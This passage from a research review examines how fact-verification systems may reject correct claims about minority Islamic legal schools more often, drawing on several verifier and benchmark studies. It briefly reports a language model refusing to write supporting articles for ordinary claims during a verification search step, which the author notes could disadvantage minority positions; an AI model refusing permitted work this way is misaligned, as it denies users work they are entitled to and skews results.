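*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that results don't transfer between datasets. It describes a shared task, in which teams submit systems for a common test, on detecting false statements in Arabic answers. On the same scale, the best system for unseen questions scored 0.94 on the development data but 0.77 on the test data, which contained only questions chosen because language models tend to get them wrong. An audit of schools therefore needs human labels on the claims about each school, even if a verifier's error rate has been carefully measured on another dataset.

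A threshold tuned on one kind of claim can fail on another. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using easy examples that paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. It caught only 37% of SciFact's 71 unsupported claims, whose passages were on topic. Raising the threshold enough to catch 90% of those claims would have flagged about 46% of the research assistants' citations.

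Misattributed claims about schools of law are difficult for the same reason. A page about the absentee funeral prayer contradicts the claim "the Hanafi school holds that the prayer is prescribed" but is on the same topic. A developer who tunes the threshold with irrelevant passages could therefore overestimate specificity for every school, especially those whose rulings usually appear beside rival schools' rulings.

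Goo and colleagues also warn against giving the verifier only the start of each passage, because doing so inflated the unsupported rate severalfold. Comparative works on Islamic law often list the schools in the order Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i, Hanbali. A verifier given only the beginning of such a passage could reject more Hanbali claims simply because the Hanbali view comes last.

### Two verifiers on Reddit's answers

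Similar disagreement appeared in a check of Reddit Answers, a deployed product that responds to a question by retrieving posts and comments from across Reddit and writing a summary with quotations. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) split some of its answers into atomic claims. They checked 2,000 of the claims with MiniCheck-7B, a model built for checking factual consistency, and with GPT-4o-mini, using a prompt that asked whether the evidence supported the claim.

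The verifiers checked each claim against three sets of comments: those the answer quoted, those it listed without quoting, and the eight most similar comments that were retrieved but not used. A claim counted as unsupported only if none of the three sets supported it.

| | MiniCheck: supported | MiniCheck: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: supported | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini: unsupported | 2.3% | 8.7% |

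MiniCheck rejected 28.8% of the claims and GPT-4o-mini rejected 11.0%. MiniCheck also rejected about four-fifths of the claims that GPT-4o-mini rejected, as one would expect if they differed mainly in strictness. But their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.42 on the quoted comments and 0.09, close to chance, on the unused ones.

Goyal and colleagues treat the 8.7% of claims that both verifiers rejected as a conservative sign that some claims lack support, and say that the true rate can't be determined. No human labelled the claims. Two models can misread the same paraphrase, so the 8.7% may include correct claims, and both verifiers may have accepted some unsupported ones.

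The sample would also allow a comparison between large and small communities. Half of the claims came from answers to questions first asked in large communities (median 3.5 million subscribers) and half from smaller ones (median 210,000). Goyal and colleagues compare the unsupported rates by subject rather than by community size.

In the study, Reddit Answers retrieved sources less consistently for smaller communities. Given the same question twice, it returned identical sources 42% of the time for large communities and 25% for small ones. A verifier with a similar search system might give less consistent verdicts on a small school, so an auditor should check whether repeated runs vary more for some schools than others.

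Reddit Answers rarely used unpopular comments. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of those in the retrieved threads but only 0.5% of those it used. A verifier that checks only what an answer asserts can't detect a minority view that the answer leaves out. An audit that takes its claims from generated answers would also miss these omitted views, which is another reason to write the claims independently.

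### Are comparisons between groups steadier?

Goyal and colleagues suggest that differences between subjects may be more reliable than the overall rates. If so, an auditor might be able to rank schools without human labels, because an overly strict verifier would be too strict about all of them.

Finance had the highest unsupported rate under both verifiers, at 37.5% with MiniCheck and 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. The sample was balanced across four subjects, so the other three must have averaged about 25.9% with MiniCheck and 10.2% with GPT-4o-mini. The finance rate was therefore 1.4 times the average of the others with MiniCheck and 1.3 times with GPT-4o-mini. These ratios are closer to each other than the differences, which were 11.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

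This is weak evidence that the ranking is stable. With four subjects, two verifiers ranking them at random would agree on the worst one a quarter of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 3.3-point difference also has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 6.7 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats claims from the same answer as independent.

Even a stable ranking of schools could reflect only differences in how often the claims were right. Suppose a language model gets 90% of its Hanafi claims right but only 60% of its Maliki claims. A verifier with AttrScore's SciFact error rates would mark 14% of the Hanafi claims and 28% of the Maliki claims unsupported. With GPT-4o's error rates, the figures would be 58% and 69%. Both verifiers would rank the Maliki school worse, although each has the same error rates for both schools.

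Which school has the higher false-negative rate can also change with strictness, as it did with claim difficulty in the earlier example based on Heckman's argument. Running several verifiers on the same human-labelled claims is still useful. If they all have higher false-negative rates for the same school, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model, though they could still share a bias.

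### Checkers tested on Islamic content

Researchers have tested several automatic checkers on Islamic material. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task on quotations, whose competing systems are the closest of these to an evidence-based verifier. Six language models answered questions and quoted Qur'an verses and hadiths, which are reports of Muhammad's words and deeds. Experts in Islamic studies marked each quotation correct or incorrect by checking it against the Qur'an and six hadith collections. The competing systems then had to reproduce those labels.

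The most accurate system searched the reference texts for near matches and used a language model to compare the wording. It labelled 89.8% of the quotations correctly (91.2% of verses and 86.6% of hadiths). Labelling every quotation accurate would have scored 70%. Given these figures, the system's false-negative rate could be anywhere from zero, if it erred only by accepting inaccurate quotations, to about 15%, if it erred only by rejecting accurate ones.

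Mubarak and colleagues report separate results for verses and hadiths but not for schools or sects. The choice of reference could create a gap between groups. The six hadith collections in the reference are the standard Sunni ones, and Shi'is rely mainly on others. The *Muwatta* of Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, is also usually not counted among the six. An accurate quotation of a hadith found only in one of these other books would have no match in the reference, so a checker that followed the rules would reject it.

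Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, add a third option to the quotation task, which is to withhold a verdict. Their system combines outputs from seven language-model runs and withholds a verdict when the runs disagree too much. This may be sensible for sacred texts, where a false endorsement is serious. But if the runs disagree more often about obscure books, the system will withhold more verdicts for the groups that use them. An audit should count withheld verdicts as "unsupported" and also report them separately.

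In the Islamic part of the 2026 shared task, each system reads an Arabic question and a language model's answer, decides whether the answer contains a false or unsupported statement, and then picks the correct answer from six options. The organisers banned search and limited the models to 13 billion parameters, so the systems had to rely largely on what they had learned in training. On 200 test questions, the best system scored 88.2 out of 100 when it could see the six options before judging the answer, and 85.9 when it couldn't.

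That score averages two measures of performance, so it doesn't give a false-negative rate, and Alansari and colleagues don't divide the main results by school. The dataset would make such a division difficult, partly because its published records have no field for school. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) also report in *HalluTruthQA-4K* that the experts who wrote the questions revised or removed any with several defensible answers. This makes scoring easier, but it also removes questions such as whether the absentee funeral prayer is prescribed, unless the wording specifies a school.

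Attribution deserves attention because 61% of the errors marked in the dataset's answers about Islam involved faulty use of evidence, such as an unsupported addition, a wrong citation or a statement credited to the wrong source. In science answers, 93% of the errors were wrong facts. One such error makes the whole answer count as false in this dataset, even if the main point is right. An audit of schools needs a separate label for each claim, because otherwise a wrong page number could make a correct account of Maliki law count as false.

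*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) examines the mistakes of one system built for this task. The system accepted an answer that attributed a prayer in the Qur'an to the prophet Hud instead of the prophet Shu'ayb. The answer was fluent and on topic, and only the name was wrong. A claim that attributes a position to the wrong school contains the same kind of error, so a verifier with this weakness would probably accept many such claims.

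The system scored 91.2 out of 100, but it may have been trained on some of the answers it was tested on. Ziani lists 600 items from the dataset as training material and reports results on 600 items, without describing a separate test set.

Another of Ziani's examples shows how a single reference answer can distort the score. When asked which verse of the Qur'an makes fasting obligatory, a language model cited 2:185, while the reference answer was 2:183. Ziani considers both defensible, since 2:185 also commands fasting in Ramadan. Yet a checker scores higher if it rejects 2:185 than if it accepts it. Similarly, if a disputed point of law had only one reference answer, a checker could raise its score by rejecting the answers of every legal school but one.

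A limited search for verifier errors broken down by *madhhab* found only tests that treat Islamic knowledge as a single category. It found no audit comparing a verifier's errors on majority and minority positions within any religion.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning news

An early related audit compared political groups. Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms*, trained five standard classifiers on about 102,000 news articles from 24 outlets. The classifiers labelled each article "real" or "fake" from features such as length, emotional tone and choice of words. They looked up no evidence, so they were not fact verifiers.

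The most accurate classifier correctly classified 87% of left-leaning articles and 88% of right-leaning ones, but it was 25 percentage points less likely to label a right-leaning article "real" than a left-leaning one. All five classifiers differed in the same direction, by 16 to 25 points, and Park and colleagues describe this difference as bias.

The published figures don't include false-negative rates, but they are enough to estimate them. The number of articles from each outlet gives the share with a "real" reference label. The difference and ratio between the two groups' rates of "real" verdicts give the share of articles the classifier accepted in each group. Its accuracy then determines how the errors divide between false negatives and false positives.

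| Most accurate classifier | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with the reference label "real" | 71% | 39% |
| Articles that the classifier labelled "real" | 64% | 39% |
| False-negative rate | 14% | 16% |
| Specificity | 90% | 91% |

The gap in false-negative rates is only about 1 point, and about 3 to 4 points for the other four classifiers. All five gaps disadvantage right-leaning outlets, but they are much smaller than the differences that Park and colleagues emphasise. A perfect classifier would show a 32-point difference in "real" labels, because the reference labels differ by that much.

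Park and colleagues reduced the difference from 25 points to 4 by changing the verdicts on borderline articles in favour of right-leaning outlets and against left-leaning ones. Overall accuracy fell from 88% to 83%. By the same arithmetic, the adjusted classifier classified about 55% of right-leaning articles as "real", when only 39% had that reference label. It must therefore have accepted at least a quarter of the right-leaning articles whose reference label was "fake". It also rejected at least 18% of the left-leaning articles whose reference label was "real".

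Park and colleagues question whether the reference labels should be decisive, since conservatives already distrust fact-checkers. This objection is stronger here than it would be for attributed claims about a school of law. The labels are also crude, because each article gets its outlet's rating. Two sites, Drudge Report and Instapundit, supply 87% of the right-leaning articles labelled "fake". The researchers also split articles at random between training and testing, so a classifier could do well by recognising an outlet's style, and the small gaps might not hold for outlets absent from the training data.

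More recent comparisons, such as those by Azime and colleagues and by Ahmad and colleagues, group claims by language. They don't compare rival positions within the same language, which an audit of schools of thought would have to do.

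## Experiments that separate failed search from misjudged evidence

When a verifier rejects a correct claim about the Maliki school, the search may have missed the supporting manual, the judge may have misread it, or a rule may have overturned the judge's verdict. Each cause needs a different fix, but the label is "unsupported" in every case. No published experiment appears to separate these causes for schools of thought. The closest evidence comes from verifiers tested on general claims.

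### The same claims in small and full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues checked 293 claims twice with the same verifier. The claims came from FEVER, which is based on Wikipedia; FEVER 2.0, which includes claims written to make verifiers fail; and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims. Annotators had already marked the evidence for 228 of them.

The verifier first searched small collections that held only this marked evidence, with about 50 Wikipedia passages for each FEVER dataset and one to ten notes for each AVeriTeC claim. It then searched the full sources, which contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages. The judge was a model with 9 billion parameters.

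Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. Pavlíček and colleagues also recorded how far the marked evidence got through the verifier for each of the 228 claims. The verifier made many mistakes even when the evidence reached the judge, so failed search was not the only cause.

| What happened to the marked evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
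|---|---|---|
| Some of it was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not return all of it | 0 | 28 |
| The selection step dropped some of it | 2 | 3 |
| All of it reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The system failed to produce a valid answer | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The small collections work much like a fixed-evidence test, because the judge received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims. Better search could therefore have fixed at most two of the 62 errors, which no one could tell from the final accuracy alone.

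### Errors with the evidence in hand

The most common error in the small collections was answering "not enough information" when the reference label was "supported" or "refuted". The verifier did this for 34 claims, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33 and gave a different verdict on the other 18, which a rule then changed to "not enough information".

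The judge often seemed to require an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it did not treat "started living" as a reference to birth or divide two stated numbers to check a percentage. These explanations are tentative because Pavlíček and colleagues sorted the cases with a language model's help and no independent human check. A judge this literal might also reject the Maliki ruling if the only evidence for it is al-Qarafi's remark about prayer over the dead "who is present".

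The 18 overturned verdicts are part of a larger set of 24, which includes claims with other reference labels. The four rules had very different effects:

| Rule | Verdicts overturned | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage must point the same way as the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| The evidence must cover what the claim asserts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
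| Conflicting passages require a "conflicting" verdict, and vice versa | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| The passages must establish who made a reported statement and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Most of these changes don't matter for an audit of false negatives, because only 7 of the 33 claims had the reference label "supported". The whole test had 84 such claims. The judge abstained on three of the seven, called one refuted and found conflicting evidence on another. The rules overturned a correct "supported" verdict on the other two. In both cases, two passages each gave part of the support, and the judge hadn't marked either as sufficient.

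That pattern could still put a small legal school at a disadvantage. One manual may state a ruling while another identifies it as the school's preferred opinion, so a verifier would need both passages. For a larger school, a modern summary may state both facts in one sentence.

The same rule also prevented wrong acceptances. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its reasoning, the judge concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". Because there was no supporting passage, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues count this result as wrong because the reference label was "refuted", but in an audit that combines all verdicts other than "supported", the rule corrected the error. It did this for five claims, so switching it off would have let through two correct claims and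 at least five false ones.

### The review triggered by "according to"

An attributed claim can trigger the extra review in the rule about reported statements. Fifteen of the 293 claims triggered it, and it blocked ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. Two of those seven claims didn't report a statement. One used "declared" in a sentence about a county's first coronavirus case. The other was about revenue that "goes to states", and the program wrongly treated "states" as a verb. "The Maliki school states that..." could trigger the review in the same way.

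All seven lost verdicts were refutations. Changing "refuted" to "not enough information" leaves a claim unsupported, so the review had no measured effect on the false-negative rate in this experiment. It might affect that rate for schools of law, since a school's doctrine usually has no single speaker or date for the review to confirm. The effect could also differ between schools. If one school's manuals often report a founder's words ("Ahmad said...") and another's state the doctrine directly, claims copied from them would trigger the review at different rates.

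Nobody has tested whether the review affects schools unequally. An auditor could test this by submitting each school's claims in two forms, one with "according to" and one with "holds that". The auditor should compare the verdicts before and after the review, because the judge may also react to the wording.

A rule's effect on accuracy also depends on which model judges the evidence. In a separate test, Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten models from eight families. They left out the review of reported statements, and the net effect of the other three rules ranged from four more correct verdicts to 15 fewer. The model with 15 fewer often rated the evidence as covering too little of a claim it had marked "supported", and the coverage rule alone overturned 15 of its verdicts. That rule applies only to "supported" verdicts, so it can directly raise the false-negative rate,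 although it never took effect in the main experiment.

Most abstentions in this test came from the judge rather than the rules. The ten models ended with "not enough information" 476 times on claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", and the judge gave 391 of those verdicts. At least seven of the ten models abstained on 26 of the 215 claims. Replacing the judge might therefore leave many of the same claims rejected, though Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence in this test was complete.

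### What changed with the full collections

On claims with marked evidence in the two Wikipedia datasets, the verifier made 27 errors with each collection, even though the judge received complete evidence for 18 fewer claims with the full collection. Other passages may have settled those claims, or the model's training may have supplied the answers. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a missing passage caused a wrong verdict.

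Almost all the lost accuracy on Wikipedia came from 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The verifier's verdict matched that label for 49 of them with the small collections and 14 with the full one. With more text on the subject, the judge nearly always chose "supported" or "refuted" instead. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence justified these verdicts. Any unjustified "supported" verdicts would lower specificity, and this error could be more common for a large school with many related texts online than for a small one.

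On AVeriTeC, the verifier failed to accept 4 of the 21 supported claims with the small collections (19%) and 7 with the full ones (33%). These false-negative rates are rough, and with so few claims the difference could easily be chance. The evidence also changed form, from annotators' notes in the small collections to web pages in the full ones. Among the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the full collection, correct verdicts of any kind still fell from 26 to 13, so adding the missing pages for the other claims might have helped less than the table of errors suggests.

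More elaborate searching did not solve the problem. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim, while the ordinary system used about one. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate than the ordinary system, with an interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, attribute more of the error to search and call retrieval the main bottleneck. When they gave two Llama models annotated evidence instead of passages retrieved by word matching, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points on four datasets. The two studies are compatible because a verifier can lose accuracy through poor search and also misjudge the evidence it finds. Neither comparison includes false-negative rates.

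Bad evidence can also make a verifier less accurate than no evidence. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts, Usmanova and colleagues found that the two models were 24 and 19 points less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. The posts shared fewer words with their correct evidence than the claims in the other three datasets did with theirs. The same problem may arise when a modern English claim is checked against a medieval legal manual.

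### When a language model writes the search query

Some verifiers ask a language model to write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then search for real passages that resemble the article rather than the claim itself. The article can supply useful words that the claim lacks, but it also lets the model's knowledge and refusals affect the search before any judging begins.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested this step in the HerO verifier, using 500 AVeriTeC claims and a small Llama 3.1 model. They asked the model to write articles that supported each claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view, and ran the rest of the system separately on each set. The supporting and refuting articles led to quite different evidence, with only 42% of the documents found by either search appearing in both.

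The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when told to write in support of them, compared with 5 under the normal prompt and 2 when told to refute them. One of the refused claims was that 5G causes COVID-19. Bakke and Heggelund describe the refused claims in one place as ones the model believes to be false, and elsewhere as potentially harmful. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

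Either kind of refusal could disadvantage a minority position. A model might decline to write in support of a school's unusual ruling on punishment, even though the verifier only needs to check whether the school holds it. The search would then have less text resembling the manual, and the right passage might never reach the judge. A model could also write a fluent article that attributes the Shafi'i ruling to the Maliki school, which would direct the search towards Shafi'i pages.

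The measured effect on final verdicts was small. The supporting articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 percentage points, despite the refusals, and the other two sets changed no category by more than 0.8 points. But changes to individual verdicts could cancel out in these totals. For one claim about a politician and hospice fraud, the normal prompt led to "not enough evidence", the supporting articles to "conflicting evidence", and the other two sets to "refuted".

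Obscure claims may gain less from this kind of search even without refusals. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) found that model-written articles improved fact verification on three benchmarks, but the gains were consistent only when the articles contained sentences that followed from the correct evidence. The model apparently already knew much of what it was meant to help find. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in document search. If a model knows one school's law better than another's, searching with its articles could widen the gap between them. An auditor can test for this by comparing searches that use the model's article with searches that use only the claim, and by counting refusals for each school.

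### When finding nothing counts as refutation

After a failed search, the verdict also depends on what the labels mean. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a lack of evidence leads to "not enough information". Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, instead use "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims for which a thorough search finds no support. They use "uncertain" when there is relevant evidence but it doesn't settle the question.

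They argue that the burden of proof lies with the claim, as in a statistical test that keeps the null hypothesis until there is enough evidence to reject it. "Refute" then means that the evidence doesn't justify accepting the claim, which is weaker than saying it is false. This reading is reasonable for a proposed interaction between two proteins if researchers have studied both closely and never reported that they interact.

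It is hard to know when a search has been thorough. On 406 claims from molecular biology, a language model agreed with the reference labels 60% of the time when it read one abstract chosen by experts, and 52% when it read five abstracts from a simple search. The model gave too many "refute" verdicts in both cases, which Ai and colleagues attribute to treating missing support as refutation.

For a poorly digitised school, finding nothing is also weaker evidence that a claim is false. Suppose that half of the claims about each school are correct. The search finds support for 95% of the correct majority claims and 60% of the correct minority claims, but never for a false claim. Among claims with no support found, the share that is actually correct is

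Majority: 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 1) ≈ 5%

Minority: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 1) ≈ 29%

A "refuted" label based on a failed search would therefore be wrong almost six times as often for the minority school. The choice of definition doesn't change the false-negative rate, since both labels count as unsupported, but it can change the consequences. A training reward that penalises only contradictions would penalise a failed search under this definition but not under the usual one.

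Systems also differ in how often they answer "not enough information". From memory alone, the Llama model in Bakke and Heggelund's study gave this verdict for 235 of the 500 claims, but with search connected it did so for only 12. A system that gives this verdict so rarely could easily label a correct minority claim "refuted" when the search results are poor.

### Dividing a gap between search, judge and rules

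Based on these experiments, an auditor could run every matched pair twice, once with the verifier's normal search and once with passages known to settle the claims. In each run, the system saves the judge's verdict before and after the rules apply, so two runs give results for four conditions. Random differences between runs can't affect the comparison of rules on and off, because both verdicts come from the same run.

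Take the invented audit of 400 matched pairs, with false-negative rates of 16% and 25%, and suppose the four conditions give these results:

| Condition | Majority FNR | Minority FNR | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal search, rules on | 16% | 25% | 9 |
| Normal search, rules off | 12% | 17% | 5 |
| Fixed evidence, rules on | 9% | 13% | 4 |
| Fixed evidence, rules off | 7% | 9% | 2 |

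The last row shows the judge's share of the gap, which is the 2 points that remain with good evidence and no rules. How the other 7 points divide between search and the rules depends on the order of the changes. Supplying the evidence first lowers the gap from 9 points to 4, and switching off the rules then lowers it to 2, so search accounts for 5 points and the rules for 2. In the opposite order, the rules account for 4 points (9 to 5) and search for 3 (5 to 2).

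The shares differ because some rejections need both a poor search and a strict rule. For example, the search may find only two partly relevant passages, and a rule may then demand one that is sufficient alone. Better evidence would rescue the claim, and so would removing the rule, so whichever change comes first gets the credit. Because every claim goes through all four conditions, the auditor can count these cases:

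| What makes the verifier accept the claim | Majority claims | Minority claims | Part of the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only better evidence | 20 | 32 | 3 |
| Only switching off the rules | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Either change alone | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Neither change, even together | 28 | 36 | 2 |
| All rejected claims | 64 | 100 | 9 |

Averaging the two orders would give search 4 points, the rules 3 and the judge 2. The table of counts is more useful to an engineer than this average because it shows that better evidence alone would remove 5 points and removing the rules alone would remove 4. In a real audit, the table would need more rows, since some claims may need both changes and a few may fail only when the evidence improves.

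Before removing a rule, the engineer should check how that rule affects false claims. The audit needs misattributed controls in all four conditions, with passages on the same topic. In the small Wikipedia collections, the verifier made one error on the 39 "not enough information" claims for which the collection held nothing relevant, and 15 errors on the 26 for which it held evidence about a related claim.

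An auditor can divide the search share further by recording whether the decisive passage was in the collection, in the search results and in the packet for the judge. The auditor can then see whether to add texts or improve the search. Some deployed systems already keep much of this information. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic question-answering service that has optional steps for expanding the query and reordering the results, and marks which retrieved sources an answer cites. The service doesn't verify claims, and its published results aren't divided by school.

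Measuring how much of a gap comes from search and how much from the judge also takes many more claims than detecting the gap. If 10% of pairs are discordant, an audit needs about 1,960 pairs to reliably detect a 2-point gap. With 400 pairs, the auditor could be confident that the 9-point gap exists but not that the judge contributes to it.

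## Tests of what language models know about different schools

If a verifier rejects more Maliki than Hanafi claims even when both have good evidence, one possible reason is that the language model judging them knows less Maliki law. The benchmarks FiqhQA, IslamicMMLU and IslamicLegalBench test what models know about Islamic law. None of them tests a verifier, because none has a model judge whether a passage supports a claim.

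It helps to separate three tasks:

- *Recall:* the model states the Maliki ruling on a question from memory.
- *Default choice:* the model gives a ruling when the question names no school.
- *Recognition of support:* the model reads a passage and decides whether it supports a claim such as "the Maliki school holds that the prayer is not prescribed".

A verifier's judge needs recognition of support, while the benchmarks measure mostly recall and, in one case, default choice.

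### Recalling each school's ruling

Atif and colleagues asked six language models, in English and Arabic, for each of the four schools' rulings on the 120 FiqhQA questions. GPT-4o rated each answer fully correct, partly correct or fully wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The table gives the share of fully correct answers for the three strongest models, with the fully wrong share in brackets. All three models are now old, so the differences between schools matter more than the scores.

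| Model and language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56% (10%) | 37% (23%) | 41% (18%) | 49% (15%) |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30% (22%) | 26% (21%) | 29% (12%) | 28% (20%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50% (9%) | 34% (22%) | 36% (19%) | 42% (12%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31% (22%) | 17% (28%) | 28% (19%) | 26% (23%) |
| Fanar, English | 35% (26%) | 35% (33%) | 42% (19%) | 35% (24%) |
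| Fanar, Arabic | 31% (25%) | 23% (26%) | 28% (21%) | 29% (25%) |

In English, GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on Hanafi rulings than on Maliki ones. The choice of topics can't explain this gap, because every school had the same 120 questions, and chance is an unlikely explanation (the 95% interval is about 7 to 31 points). In Atif and colleagues' results, Gemini also scored lower on Maliki rulings, by 16 points in English and 14 in Arabic, although they write that it shows no such disparity.

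The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's training data may contain more Hanafi material, since the Hanafi school seems to have the most text on the web. This is conjecture, because they did not examine any model's training data. Alternatively, the Maliki reference answers may contain more mistakes, since the researchers know Hanafi law best. Such mistakes would lower every model's Maliki score, and in English the Maliki score was the lowest, or tied for lowest, for five of the six models.

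GPT-4o's Hanafi advantage shrank to 4 points in Arabic, but the grading makes this hard to interpret. Across all schools, GPT-4o's fully correct answers fell from 46% in English to 28% in Arabic, while its fully wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the drop in correct answers was therefore matched by a rise in "partly correct" ones, which can include right answers that add relevant but unrequested information. The automatic grader also agreed less with human readers in Arabic (0.68, where 1 is perfect) than in English (0.77).

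GPT-4o, the grader, has a task closer to verification than the six models' tasks, because it reads two texts and decides whether they agree. But people checked only 12 answers per school in each language, and the published agreement figures aren't broken down by school, so they can't show whether GPT-4o grades Maliki answers less accurately than Hanafi ones.

In a smaller experiment, the three strongest models had instructions to answer "I don't know" if they had any doubt. Gemini gave that answer to 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. A sterner warning, which threatened the user with prison for any mistake, lowered Fanar's abstentions in English from 25% to 4%. A verifier's "not enough information" rate might also depend heavily on the language and the prompt. These results aren't broken down by school either.

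### A different ranking in IslamicMMLU

Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models with Arabic multiple-choice questions, all drawn from Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's encyclopedia of the four schools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each school.

| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
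| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 71.9 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 81.5 |
| Fanar | 67.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| Average of all 26 models | 72.8 | 73.4 | 74.9 | 77.1 |

Here the Hanafi school has the lowest average score and the Hanbali school, usually ranked as the smallest of the four, has the highest. Sixteen of the 26 models scored highest on Hanbali questions. GPT-4o did best on Hanafi rulings in FiqhQA but worst on Hanafi questions here.

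The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ. IslamicMMLU is only in Arabic, where GPT-4o's Hanafi advantage in FiqhQA was small. Models taking it pick from four options, which is easier than writing out a ruling. Each school also has its own questions, so the Hanbali ones may be easier. GPT-4o's Hanbali and Hanafi scores differ by 7.8 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 16.

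That interval assumes about 200 questions per school, although Abdelaal and colleagues describe 3,200 questions with a right answer. The percentages point to the lower number. For example, 25 of the 26 Hanafi scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 203, after rounding, and the Maliki scores fit 199 questions in the same way. The published scores on law therefore seem to come from about 800 questions, or a quarter of the set.

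An auditor predicting which school a GPT-4o-based verifier would treat worst would reach opposite answers depending on which of the two benchmarks they used. At the least, one test is not enough to conclude that the model knows Hanafi law best.

### Which school does a model choose by default?

IslamicMMLU has 800 default-choice questions, which don't mention a school and offer one ruling from each of the four schools. Abdelaal and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among the schools, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and Arabic-specialised models chose the Hanafi ruling 32% to 33% of the time.

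To test whether such preferences could be chance, they used the chi-squared statistic, which grows as the counts move away from an even split. With 800 questions, an even split gives each school 200. A 35.6% share is about 285, and if the other three schools divide the rest equally, each gets about 172:

χ² = (285 − 200)² ÷ 200 + 3 × (172 − 200)² ÷ 200 ≈ 48

A less equal division of the rest would make the figure larger. After correction for testing 26 models, a value above about 14.9 is significant. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5, at 16.06, remained significant, but GPT-5.1 should have passed easily, and so should the Arabic-specialised models, because even a 32% share over 800 questions gives at least 21.

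The reports are consistent if the test used fewer than about 250 questions. With 200 questions, a quarter of the set, GPT-5.1's share would give a value of about 12, just below the corrected cutoff. A test of that size would match the apparent size of the accuracy test, but only the counts could confirm it. Without them, it is unclear whether GPT-5.1's Hanbali preference is very strong evidence of a default or a result that could plausibly occur by chance among 26 models.

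An even split is also a doubtful standard for neutrality. One sample question asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. In the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. In the other three options, it is invalid or void, with slightly different wording. A model undecided between "valid" and "invalid" might choose the Hanafi option half the time. A model that follows the majority of schools would never choose it, and its choice among the other three would depend on their wording.

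The format also rules out what may be the best answer, that the schools disagree. In open-ended tests, *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found Gemini and Claude better than other systems at handling such uncertainty, but a model that must reply with one letter can't show this ability.

A model can also favour a school's rulings by default without knowing that school well. Abdelaal and colleagues tested five Arabic-specialised models. As a group, the models leaned towards Hanafi rulings when no school was named, but four of the five scored lowest on questions about Hanafi law. They suggest that the leaning comes from training data from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. That claim is doubtful for Saudi Arabia, whose courts follow the Hanbali school.

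### When a valid ruling counts as a hallucination

IslamicLegalBench covers seven schools: the four large Sunni ones, the Twelver and Zaydi Shi'i schools, and the Zahiri school, a small Sunni tradition. It includes ten Hanafi books but only four Twelver, three Zaydi and two Zahiri ones. Both Zahiri books are by Ibn Hazm, so that part of the test measures knowledge of one jurist rather than the whole school.

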